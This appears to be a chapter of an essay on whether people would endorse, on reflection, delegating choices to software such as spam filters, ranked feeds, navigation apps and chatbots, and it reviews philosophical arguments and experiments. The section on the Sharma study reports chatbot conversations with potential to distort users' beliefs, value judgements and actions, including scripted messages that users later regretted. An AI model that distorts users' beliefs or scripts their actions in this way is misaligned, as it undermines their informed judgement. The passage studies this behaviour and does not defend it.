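If Ruth has no reason to care what a better-informed version of herself would say, that version's refusal can't show that a delegation disrespects her. In 1995, Connie Rosati raised this objection to theories like Railton's. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains that a fully informed adviser may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks. To understand how friends feel when someone points out all their faults, the adviser has to empathise with them. A person without empathy may be unmoved by what such an adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely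 because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of contented obtuseness, the adviser has to appreciate each from the inside, which takes a different character for each life. An adviser who could take on either character would have no settled character with which to prefer one life. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) likewise concludes that the approach is unworkable. Some experiences also exclude others. Nobody who has lived in a town for 40 years can still see it as a newcomer does.

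Norlin answers that these objections apply to *full* information. An account that requires only what a person is capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati, who herself wrote of people who are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The conditions for endorsing a delegation are similarly modest. Ruth can learn the relevant facts about her spam filter in ten minutes without becoming a different person.

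That answer is weaker for delegations that could change someone's character. Suppose Ruth lets a chatbot draft every difficult message to her friends for 20 years. She may become less able to write them and care less about it, so present and future Ruth could disagree about whether delegating was a good idea. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation, alongside her current desires. If Ruth wants to be a friend who finds her own words, that ideal is a reason against delegating now, even when she would rather have the draft.

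### Is there an answer to find?

Infante and colleagues dispute the assumption that people have hidden, consistent preferences. They say that Thaler and Sunstein, like many behavioural economists, implicitly assume an "inner rational agent" in each person, whose sound judgements are distorted by a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

Their main example is a cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find out what Joe really prefers, a follower of Thaler and Sunstein would remove his limitations. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But reasoning may not settle how to weigh health against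 enjoyment, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. He makes no mistake if he follows that inclination, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

Defaults create the same difficulty. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues cite, students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Neither price is obviously the irrational one. Ruth might similarly object to losing suggested replies if she already had them but decline to switch them on if she didn't, and it would be unclear which answer was her real view.

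Sometimes there is no real view, and the second premise doesn't always require one. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. A shopping agent would fail the endorsement test just as clearly if it bought the same headphones from a seller that charged more but offered no better delivery or service.

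People can also have a firm opinion about an arrangement without having one about the options. Joe may be indifferent between cake and fruit but object if he learns that the cake is at the front because a bakery paid for the position. He would be judging the goal of the display, which doesn't require a hidden preference for either dessert.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another defense of the search for corrected preferences. He argues that we can make sense of them without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. For Ruth, this could mean pointing out that she wants to sleep more but also approves of autoplay at midnight. She can then revise either attitude, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one she should revise.

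### Approval that the delegation creates

A company could defend almost any default by waiting until people are used to it and then asking whether they like it. Sunstein describes a woman, Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes the plan and doesn't want to switch. If she had instead been enrolled in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one and not wanted to switch either, so her own judgement would support whichever default she was given.

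Preferences can also shift against whatever a person chooses. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. Mary, by contrast, will later judge in favour of whatever she gets. Neither person's preferences provide a fixed standard for comparing their two possible lives.

Sunstein answers that someone has to investigate directly which plan would serve Mary better, or find out what informed people choose when no default is in place. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that approval after a nudge is stable. He discusses Thomas, another of Sunstein's examples, who agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises its benefits. Sugden suggests that shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused.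 The nudge brought out one of the judgements Thomas was capable of making, rather than replacing one lasting preference with another.

A better test for delegation would show Mary both plans side by side, and tell her that she would probably have been content with either, before counting her contentment as endorsement. If she still has no preference, both plans are acceptable by this standard, and the company may choose between them for its own reasons. Companies would keep some freedom to profit from defaults, but less than if contentment were enough.

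Christman's condition helps with opinions, for which a comparison may no longer be possible. Warning people about a biased writing assistant did not undo its effect on their views. A writer might learn everything about the assistant and still hold the opinion it gave her, but she could also say that she would have resisted had she known what was happening. Her continued agreement with the opinion doesn't commit her to approving of the process that led her to it.

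Jon Elster described a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. People may similarly stop wanting things they can't have, and so approve of whatever is left. A patient who can no longer phone the dental practice may decide she never liked talking to receptionists. If the practice offered the phone line again, her choice might not reveal what she used to want, because her taste has adapted.

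Elster's problem doesn't undermine the argument about respect, because it concerns people who endorse a delegation and perhaps shouldn't. The argument rests only on the claim that a delegation fails to respect people if they would reject it. His examples suggest that some delegations people would endorse also fail to respect them, and that approval is weakest as evidence where people have gone longest without an alternative. But not every adaptation is suspect. If Ruth stops wanting to plan routes because she considers how little she enjoyed it, she has changed her preference for a reason she can state and reconsider.

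### Judging kinds instead of single choices

Nobody can reflect on every small decision. If software makes 200 of them for Ruth each day, spending five minutes on each would take her 16 hours and 40 minutes. In Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein argues that demanding choices from people with limited attention intrudes on their autonomy in its own way.

But she can judge kinds of delegation, such as "removing junk from my mail" or "choosing my route to work." If her 200 daily decisions fall into 20 kinds and each kind takes half an hour to consider, she needs ten hours, most of which she won't have to repeat.

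The difficulty is deciding how broad a kind should be. Ruth might endorse "sorting my notifications" and still object to "hiding messages from my family before school". She could have stated that exception beforehand, so it should be a separate kind. "Hiding the message in which my sister turned out to need a lift" is too narrow, because it picks out a single result after the event. A reasonable rule is to split a kind wherever a difference she could know in advance would change whether she endorses the delegation.

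Some delegations need more thought than others. A Metapsychology review of Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose* quotes his advice that defaults are generally better than active choice when, among other things, the subject is confusing or technical, people would prefer not to choose, and learning isn't important. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), he writes that the case for a default changes when people understand the subject well and their situations differ. Ruth can therefore leave her mail app's technical settings for later and start with whatever determines which of her friends she hears from.

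She also has to reconsider when a kind of delegation changes. X quadrupled the weight of replies between people who follow each other. This may have improved the feed, but endorsing the old ranking does not count as endorsing the new one.

### A spam filter

Suppose Ruth gets ten real emails a day and her spam filter loses one in 2,000 of them, or about two a year. If one of this year's two is an invitation to an old friend's wedding, she will be upset, but the filter works no worse than it did when she was happy with it. If she would still accept losing two emails a year in exchange for not sorting junk every day, she endorses the policy of using the filter, even though she regrets missing the invitation.

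She can probably endorse the process and the goal as well. She wants the junk gone and has no wish to be someone who judges spam for herself. The filter doesn't change her tastes in a way that then leads her to approve of it. She also has a real alternative, because she can check the spam folder whenever she expects something important.

The plumber whose customers' emails land in his spam folder may reach the opposite conclusion about the same software, because whether someone endorses a delegation depends on the person and their circumstances.

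### A feed that she enjoys and regrets

Ruth enjoys her feed while she is reading it and regrets it at midnight. In Frankfurt's terms, she may want her desire for sleep to be the one she acts on. Sunstein would treat this as a problem of self-control. Sugden agrees that people who have a continuing preference but sometimes fail to act on it can coherently judge themselves better off with help against temptation. But he doubts that such cases are as common as Sunstein thinks.

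Ruth's judgement at midnight isn't necessarily right. She is tired, and the pleasure is over. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements about how much something matters depend on what they are attending to. Regret directs attention to the lost sleep, just as the feed directs it to the next post. Her enjoyment also has some value.

One approach is to compare her judgement of the *policy* while she is scrolling with her judgement at other times. If she would say even while scrolling that she wished she spent less of her evening on the feed, both versions of Ruth agree, and she doesn't endorse the arrangement. If she approves of long evenings on the feed whenever she is on it and disapproves whenever she is off it, she may have no settled view. A company would then have no basis for claiming that she endorses the arrangement, nor would a critic for claiming that she rejects it.

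Her complaint may also be narrower than it seems. Perhaps she likes the first 15 minutes of the 50 and would be happy to let software choose those posts. In that case, she endorses the ranking but not a goal that rewards viewing time without limit, and she would probably accept a feed that stopped. We would not learn this by asking her to choose between this feed and no feed.

### A navigation app that never takes the scenic road

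Ruth follows her app's route to school along the ring road, which takes 24 minutes. The coast road would take 31, and the app never suggests it. She has no complaint about any particular morning, because she arrives on time and has never seen the other road.

Sunstein uses a GPS device as an example of paternalism about means. It is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but it leaves her ends alone because she picks the destination. Sugden objects that "paternalistic" loses any useful meaning if it covers all the expertise people voluntarily use, including road atlases and gardeners. Both treat the destination as the driver's goal. But Ruth entered only an address. The app added the goal of arriving as soon as possible, and that goal determined whether its route followed the coast road.

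A driver would probably endorse letting an app choose her route on an ordinary school morning, but probably not on a Sunday drive. Commuting and driving for pleasure are therefore separate kinds of delegation, even though she uses the same app and types the same sort of request for both.

Even with the commute, the app could choose the right route each morning, considered separately, and still leave Ruth with a year that she would not have chosen. On any given day, an extra 7 minutes may seem too long for a view. If she thought about the whole school year, she might decide to drive by the sea every Friday, which would add about four and a half hours over 38 weeks.

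This isn't a serious failure of respect if she can easily find the coast road. Few people would want their app to interrupt them daily with prettier routes. But she can't want a road she doesn't know about, and her satisfaction with the ring road isn't evidence that she would reject the coast road.

### A love letter from a chatbot

Suppose Ruth's brother asks a chatbot for a love letter to his girlfriend, copies it out by hand and posts it. He knows exactly what he has delegated. He could have written the letter himself, he has had all week to think about it, and he considers the chatbot's letter better than anything he could write. He may well endorse the delegation on reflection, but many people would still think he has done something wrong, or at least missed the point of a love letter.

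Part of the explanation is that the process matters for a love letter in a way it doesn't for spam. A love letter is partly evidence that its writer searched for the words. His girlfriend will read it that way, so a more eloquent letter only misleads her further. He might also, like Ruth with her difficult messages, want to be someone who can say what he feels. If so, he would be wrong to endorse the delegation even apart from the effect on his girlfriend.

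The decision also affects someone whose endorsement nobody has sought. The standard was designed for the person who delegates, and it can't establish whether he is treating another person fairly. He could learn a lot about that by imagining telling her. If he had listed what he loves about her and asked the chatbot to translate the list into her first language, he could mention this in the letter, and she might be touched by the effort. If he would endorse the delegation only if she never found out, he is depending on her ignorance, much as a company depends on Ruth's when it keeps a default she would reject if she knew about it.

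## Ways to find out which delegations people endorse

Economists infer people's revealed preferences from what they do, and their stated preferences from what they say they want. Neither is the same as endorsement on reflection. Ruth's late-night scrolling is a poor guide to whether she approves of her feed, and she would answer a survey about it within seconds, without much thought. But researchers can change the conditions under which people act or answer, and some changes bring the results closer to a considered judgement.

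### Asking people to choose

The simplest way is to remove the default and make people choose. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask people before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, which companies do to decide which ads to show. Apple's prompt has a button to allow tracking and a button to ask the app not to track, and people have to tap one to continue. Previously, apps could track anyone who had not found the setting that limited it. Industry estimates of how many people now allow tracking vary, but most are below half. Many of the people apps tracked before 2021 therefore probably never endorsed it.

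Responses to the prompt can't show how many people would refuse after thinking it over. "Track" is an unfriendly word, and someone who wants to start a game will tap whichever button seems safer. More people would probably agree if the prompt offered "relevant ads that keep this app free", and neither wording is clearly neutral.

Removing a default and asking people to choose can also leave their behaviour almost unchanged. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searches on Google. The researchers asked some of them to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users picked Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Many of these people knew little about Bing, and being asked to choose didn't teach them more, so their choices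 are weak evidence that they endorsed Google.

### Living with the alternative

In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to use the other search engine for two weeks and then asked them to choose between the two. When offered $10, 58 per cent of Google users switched to Bing. Of those, 33 per cent stayed with Bing after the payments ended.

People who accept $10 to try Bing may already like it more than average. But even if everyone who turned down the money would have chosen Google, about 19 per cent of the whole group (0.58 × 33) would have chosen Bing, compared with only 1.2 per cent when people chose without trying it first.

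Among those who stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. People who find out that a product is better than they expected can make a better-informed choice, but getting used to it is weaker evidence that they endorse the choice, as with Mary and her health plan. If habit explained everything, though, Bing users who tried Google for two weeks should have moved towards Google. Their choices were about the same as those of Bing users who had not had the trial, presumably because they already knew what Google was like. This comparison is rough because few participants used Bing to begin with.

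The researchers also offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and didn't ask them to choose again afterwards. Of those who accepted, 66 per cent were still using Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months. Asked why they had kept Bing, 38 per cent of those who had done so said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. So out of every 100 people who accepted the offer, only about 17 (0.38 × 46) still used Bing after two months and said they preferred it. A company that counted all 46 remaining users as endorsing Bing would have overestimated endorsement by a factor of more than two.

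People may also keep a product without approving of how it works. A browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results for some of the people trying Bing, so the least relevant results on each page came first. These people rated the results as less relevant and Bing as worse overall, but the researchers did not detect a significant change in how many used it. Their best estimate was a drop of 3.4 percentage points, although a drop of up to 9 would also fit the data.

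A trial can show how strongly people feel as well as which option they prefer. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks was enough to raise Bing's share among them to 31 per cent, but offering $25 raised it only to 74 per cent. So some people hardly mind which search engine they use, while others mind a great deal. Requiring everyone to use an alternative would therefore make some people worse off. Allcott and colleagues calculate that if every browser came with Bing as its default, the average person would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year. If browsers started with Bing and later asked people to choose, the average person would be about as well off as now.

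Two weeks is long enough to judge a search engine, which people use many times a day. It may be too short for a delegation that matters only occasionally, such as a fraud filter, or one that changes people slowly. A trial also requires an alternative that still exists, unlike the dental practice's phone line. (Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and one had consulted for Google, so their loyalties, if they had any, were at least divided.)

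### Limits people set for themselves

If Ruth wants to spend less time on her feed but can't stop once she has started, a trial of another feed may not reveal that. A researcher could instead offer her a way to restrict her future use. If she accepts, that is evidence that she doesn't approve of how long she spends on the feed, because someone who did would have no reason to accept the restriction.

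Allcott, Gentzkow and Song made this offer in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 Americans who had Android phones. An app let some participants set daily time limits for their other apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, but over 12 weeks they used social media and similar apps about 16 per cent less than participants without this option. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. If that average applied to Ruth, self-control problems would account for about 15 of her 50 minutes an evening.

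The 31 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the drop in use comes directly from the experiment. Both may understate the problem, because people can't limit a habit they don't know they have. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that their participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems. But some participants may have set limits because they guessed the researchers wanted them to.

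A limit also shows only that someone wants to use an app less. Ruth might set one because the ranking shows her posts that annoy her, or because it shows her posts so good that she misses her bedtime. She would endorse the ranking only in the second case, but she would set the same 20-minute limit in both.

### When refusing alone is costly

All the methods so far measure what a person wants for herself while other people carry on as before. A student may keep TikTok only because she would otherwise miss the jokes and plans her friends share there. She would keep it if asked to make an active choice, and return to it after a trial without it, yet still wish that nobody had it.

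Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this in experiments with American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Using real payments, they first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of students throughout the university, including the participant's own. On average, users were willing to pay for this, about $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

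From the first question alone, an economist would have concluded that TikTok was worth $59 to the average user. The answers to the second question suggest that much of that amount reflected users' desire to avoid being left out, a problem TikTok creates.

This method is the only one here that could detect the trouble at the dental practice, where some patients lost their phone line because of what most patients chose. It is less useful for spam filters, because Ruth's works much the same whether or not her friends have one. It also treats the product as a whole, so the students' answers don't show whether they objected to the pressure to post, the time they lost, or the way the software chose videos. Few of them had lived in a place where everyone gave up Instagram together, so most were guessing what that would be like.

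### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Companies often infer what people want from how long they use a product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective part still wants to see more. There is also a probability p that the post is so tempting that the person scrolls on without deciding to. Let v be the average value of a post while the reflective part is still interested, and W the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. Then, on average:

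posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the posts she wanted to see, and the part with p covers the posts she scrolled through after she'd had enough. She gains v − W from each post she wanted and loses W on each of the others.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, and Ruth wants to see ten posts on average, so q is 0.9. The company that runs the feed tries one change that makes the posts more tempting and another that keeps them interesting to her for longer.

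| Feed | Posts she wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen Ruth's sessions by four posts, so the company can't tell them apart by session length, even though one cuts her benefit by four-fifths and the other raises it. If the company continued in the harmful direction until p was 0.9, she would see 19 posts a session and lose 4 units of benefit. In the model, she foresees this and stops opening the app. The company would see her use rise steadily and then, without warning, fall to zero.

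In this model, the company wants only to make Ruth happy but harms her because it misreads her behaviour, so better intentions alone would not solve the problem. But the model can't show that any real feed is like the more tempting one. It also assumes that the reflective part is right about what is good for her, and her enjoyment of the feed gives some reason to doubt this. Temptation is also not always harmful, since a post can be both hard to resist and worth reading.

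### Ranking by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's behaviour on Twitter matched their stated wishes. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

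Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 of a standard deviation lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The ranking favoured political tweets that expressed anger, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, even though it shows them political tweets they say they want less.

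The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, counting a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new feed, which contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets than the engagement-based one. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

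So a feed that follows people's stated wishes may tell them mostly what they already think. The survey did not cover whether they would endorse that. Ruth might say no to each of ten posts by people who disagree with her and still not want a feed that hides all such people. Her answers would be about individual posts, so they would not show whether she endorses the policy behind the feed. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without adding more from the reader's own side.

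The new feed had only about 20 tweets to draw on, half of which the engagement-based ranking had picked. A platform with thousands of candidates might have found polite posts from the other side that people were happy to see. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring, so people may have given some of their answers little more thought than they give a click.

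### Switching the feed

Researchers can change someone's whole feed for several weeks instead of asking about single posts. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

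Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching a ranked feed off might not reverse the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users to keep a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 who finished had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the switch in both directions.

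| | Kept the chronological feed | Switched to ranked | Kept the ranked feed | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching to the ranked feed made people use X more and moved their opinions on current politics in a conservative direction. Switching away from it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow them. Those people still see the activists' posts when they return to a chronological feed.

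The comparison between the two directions of switching is less secure than the results for each one, because people who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default may be easier to influence than other users. Neither switch shows whether people endorse the ranking, since someone can welcome or resent a change in her opinions. The researchers found no significant effect on life satisfaction.

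But the result makes it harder to find out which feed people endorse by letting them try both. If Ruth has used the ranked feed for years, a month of the chronological one will show her recent posts from accounts that the ranking led her to follow, so she won't see what she would have had without ranking. She might dislike those posts and conclude that she prefers the ranked feed, when she is partly judging the ranking's effect on whom she follows. A fairer trial would first let her review the accounts she follows and remove any she didn't want.

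A trial can also include feeds that no platform offers yet, to find out whether people would be content with them. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared engagement-based and chronological feeds with one designed to show fewer posts by very frequent posters, fewer toxic posts, and more constructive conversations. Over two months of weekly surveys, the redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

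### Approval before and after acting

Chatbots are harder to study this way, because each conversation is different and people ask for most of what they get. But some chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes return to the same conversation to report what happened next. Researchers can compare the ratings with the later reports to see whether people regret what they approved of at the time.

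In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. An AI system can contribute to this in three ways, which they call distortions.

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot tells her, without evidence, that her sister is lying, it may distort her view of reality. If it calls her sister "toxic" and Ruth accepts that instead of working out what she thinks is fair, it may distort her value judgement. If it writes a message breaking off contact and Ruth sends it unchanged, it may distort her action.

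A researcher who reads only the conversation can't know what Ruth's sister did or what Ruth values. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this with a doctor's control over what a patient knows and which drugs she can get. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even when the doctor uses it well.

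Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rather than people read and rate each conversation and summarise the patterns. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort reality, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind.

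These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming and other technical work. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development. Even at these rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality.

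The ratings are approximate. When the researchers checked them against human ratings, more than 95 per cent were within one level. But there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a program that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But approval was below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted the chatbot's value judgement or acted on its script. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot commented that "it wasn't me" or that they should have followed their own intuition.

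The finding shows that people who approve of a message when they send it can still regret it later, but it doesn't show that most people who send such messages regret them. The researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's expressions of regret, so low approval in these cases is partly built into the definition. The cases would leave out users who were glad they sent the chatbot's message, because they would have shown no sign of distortion, and users who regretted sending it but never returned to the conversation.

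The exception was people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They still gave above-average approval, presumably because they had not discovered the beliefs were false. Later regret is therefore a useful test only for mistakes people can recognise. A person whose chatbot has convinced her that her neighbours are spying on her may endorse its help for years, but her endorsement does not meet the requirement that she be informed.

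In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The increase roughly coincided with new versions of Claude, but it was gradual, and it also appeared within the most personal topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started rating conversations. Complaints about simple errors would also have declined as Claude made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

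Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't get but also has an interest in the results. The other two helped write the argument about gradual disempowerment, so they had reasons to expect problems. Other researchers can apply the published rating instructions to conversations with other chatbots, but not to the conversations used in this study.

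### Why the evidence on ranked feeds conflicts

People spend more time on a ranked feed than on a chronological one, and they rate the ranked feed's posts slightly higher overall. In the X experiment, 76 per cent of participants were already using the ranked feed before the study began. A platform could cite this as evidence that people endorse its ranking. A critic could reply that people reject the political posts it picks, that they use less social media when they can set limits, and that many students would pay to have everyone leave.

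Much of this conflict disappears once the questions are separated. Ruth could prefer ranked posts to the latest ones, want fewer angry posts, want to stop after 15 minutes, and wish the whole staff room would give up the app. These views are consistent because each compares her feed with a different alternative. The platform and the critic go wrong when they treat her answer about one alternative as an answer about all of them.

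The 76 per cent is the weakest evidence, because the ranked feed was X's default. In the search engine experiment, more people kept Bing out of forgetfulness or laziness than out of preference, and people could keep a ranked feed for the same reasons.

The conflict over political posts is harder to resolve. The ranking favors posts it predicts people will react to, but people say they would rather not see them. If the standard is what people endorse on reflection, their survey answers should usually count for more than their reactions, since they can consider a survey question for longer than a post that makes them angry. But people may tell a researcher what sounds respectable. Someone who says she is tired of political arguments may still value knowing what her opponents claim.

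One way to find out is to show people what they have done before asking what they want. A platform could tell Ruth that she replied to 40 angry posts last month, let her reread some of them, and then ask whether she wants more, fewer or about the same. She could then take her behaviour into account, and the platform wouldn't have to assume that she replied because she wanted more such posts. If she chose fewer and still preferred that after a month, the platform would have little basis for claiming that her old replies showed what she really wanted.

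### A test for suggested replies

Suggested replies are easier to test than a feed, because a mail app can switch them on or off for one person without changing the messages she receives. A company could combine three of the methods by having people use the app with and without suggestions, comparing their approval at the time with their approval later, and then asking them to choose whether to keep the suggestions. The results below are invented.

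Suppose 1,000 people agree to take part for eight weeks. The company randomly picks half of them to have suggested replies for only the first four weeks, and the other half have them for only the last four. Everyone tries both arrangements, so nobody has to imagine writing without suggestions.

In both the weeks with suggested replies and the weeks without, the app occasionally asks people whether they are happy with a reply they have just sent. A week later, it shows them other replies they sent, next to the original messages, and asks whether they would send the same replies again. People regret some replies they write themselves, so the useful comparison is between the weeks with suggestions and the weeks without. It should include all replies, not just tapped suggestions, because people may tap suggestions only for messages they care little about.

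| Replies to | Suggestions | Happy with the reply when sending it | Would send it again a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | On | 97% | 95% |
| Colleagues | Off | 96% | 95% |
| Friends and family | On | 95% | 80% |
| Friends and family | Off | 95% | 91% |

If the company had asked only at the moment of sending, it would have found no problem. When asked a week later, people would take back 20 per cent of the replies they sent to friends and family in weeks with suggestions, compared with 9 per cent in weeks without. Replies to colleagues show no such difference. The company should therefore treat replying to colleagues and replying to friends as separate kinds of delegation, and it can offer them as separate choices.

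At the end, the app shows each person how many suggestions she tapped, roughly how much time they saved her, and how many of her replies she would take back. She then chooses whether to get suggestions for everyone, only for colleagues, or for nobody. The app preselects none of these options and varies their order.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who had suggestions in the last four weeks choose to have them in some form, compared with 50 per cent of those who had just gone without. Because the company assigned the order at random, the 20-point gap (with a margin of error of about 6 points) comes from what people were used to. If recent habit never turns people against what they have just had, about 50 per cent of users want suggestions whichever arrangement they had last, 30 per cent reject them either way, and 20 per cent would keep whatever they were used to.

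A company that left suggestions on and counted the people who kept them would have reported 70 per cent approval or more, since some people would never have opened the settings. The 50 per cent figure is a better estimate of how many endorse the suggestions. For the 20 per cent whose answer depends on habit, either default is acceptable. The company would wrong the other 30 per cent by presuming their approval, and it can't identify them without asking.

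Eight weeks is too short to find out whether years of tapping "Sounds good!" would make people less able or less inclined to write warmer replies. The company could repeat the choice every year, but some people's tastes may have adapted by then. It could also show people their first answers, so that they would at least notice if they had changed their minds.

The test also leaves out everyone who receives the replies. Ruth's sister might prefer three clumsy words from Ruth to a polished phrase from the app, but someone would have to ask her to find out, because the eight weeks of data cover only Ruth.

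## Measures meant to keep people checking and choosing

Suppose a mail company ran that test and learned that people regret many of the suggested replies they send to friends. It could switch those suggestions off by default, or keep them and try to make people think before tapping, for example by asking Ruth to type a few words of her own first. Designers tried measures like this well before current chatbots, and European lawmakers have since added rules about oversight and choice.

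### Deciding before seeing the advice

One measure is to have people decide before they see the software's advice. They then have their own answer to compare with it, and a disagreement may make them look again. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think. Doctors use checklists for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one design, people had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison,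 people also worked without AI, or with advice and an explanation that appeared immediately.

The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is a calculation from the other two.

| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

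With the forcing functions, people were right more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people without AI. They also seem to have rejected some good advice. If they gain 19 points when the AI is wrong and lose 5 when it is right, and e is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing improves accuracy only if

19e > 5(1 − e)

which means that the AI has to be wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. With an AI that is wrong one time in 20, forcing people to think would lower their accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is small enough to be chance, but even without it, the gain with such an AI would be only about one point.

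The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the advice over simply making them wait for it. People found these designs somewhat more complex than seeing the advice immediately. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may choose the wrong one.

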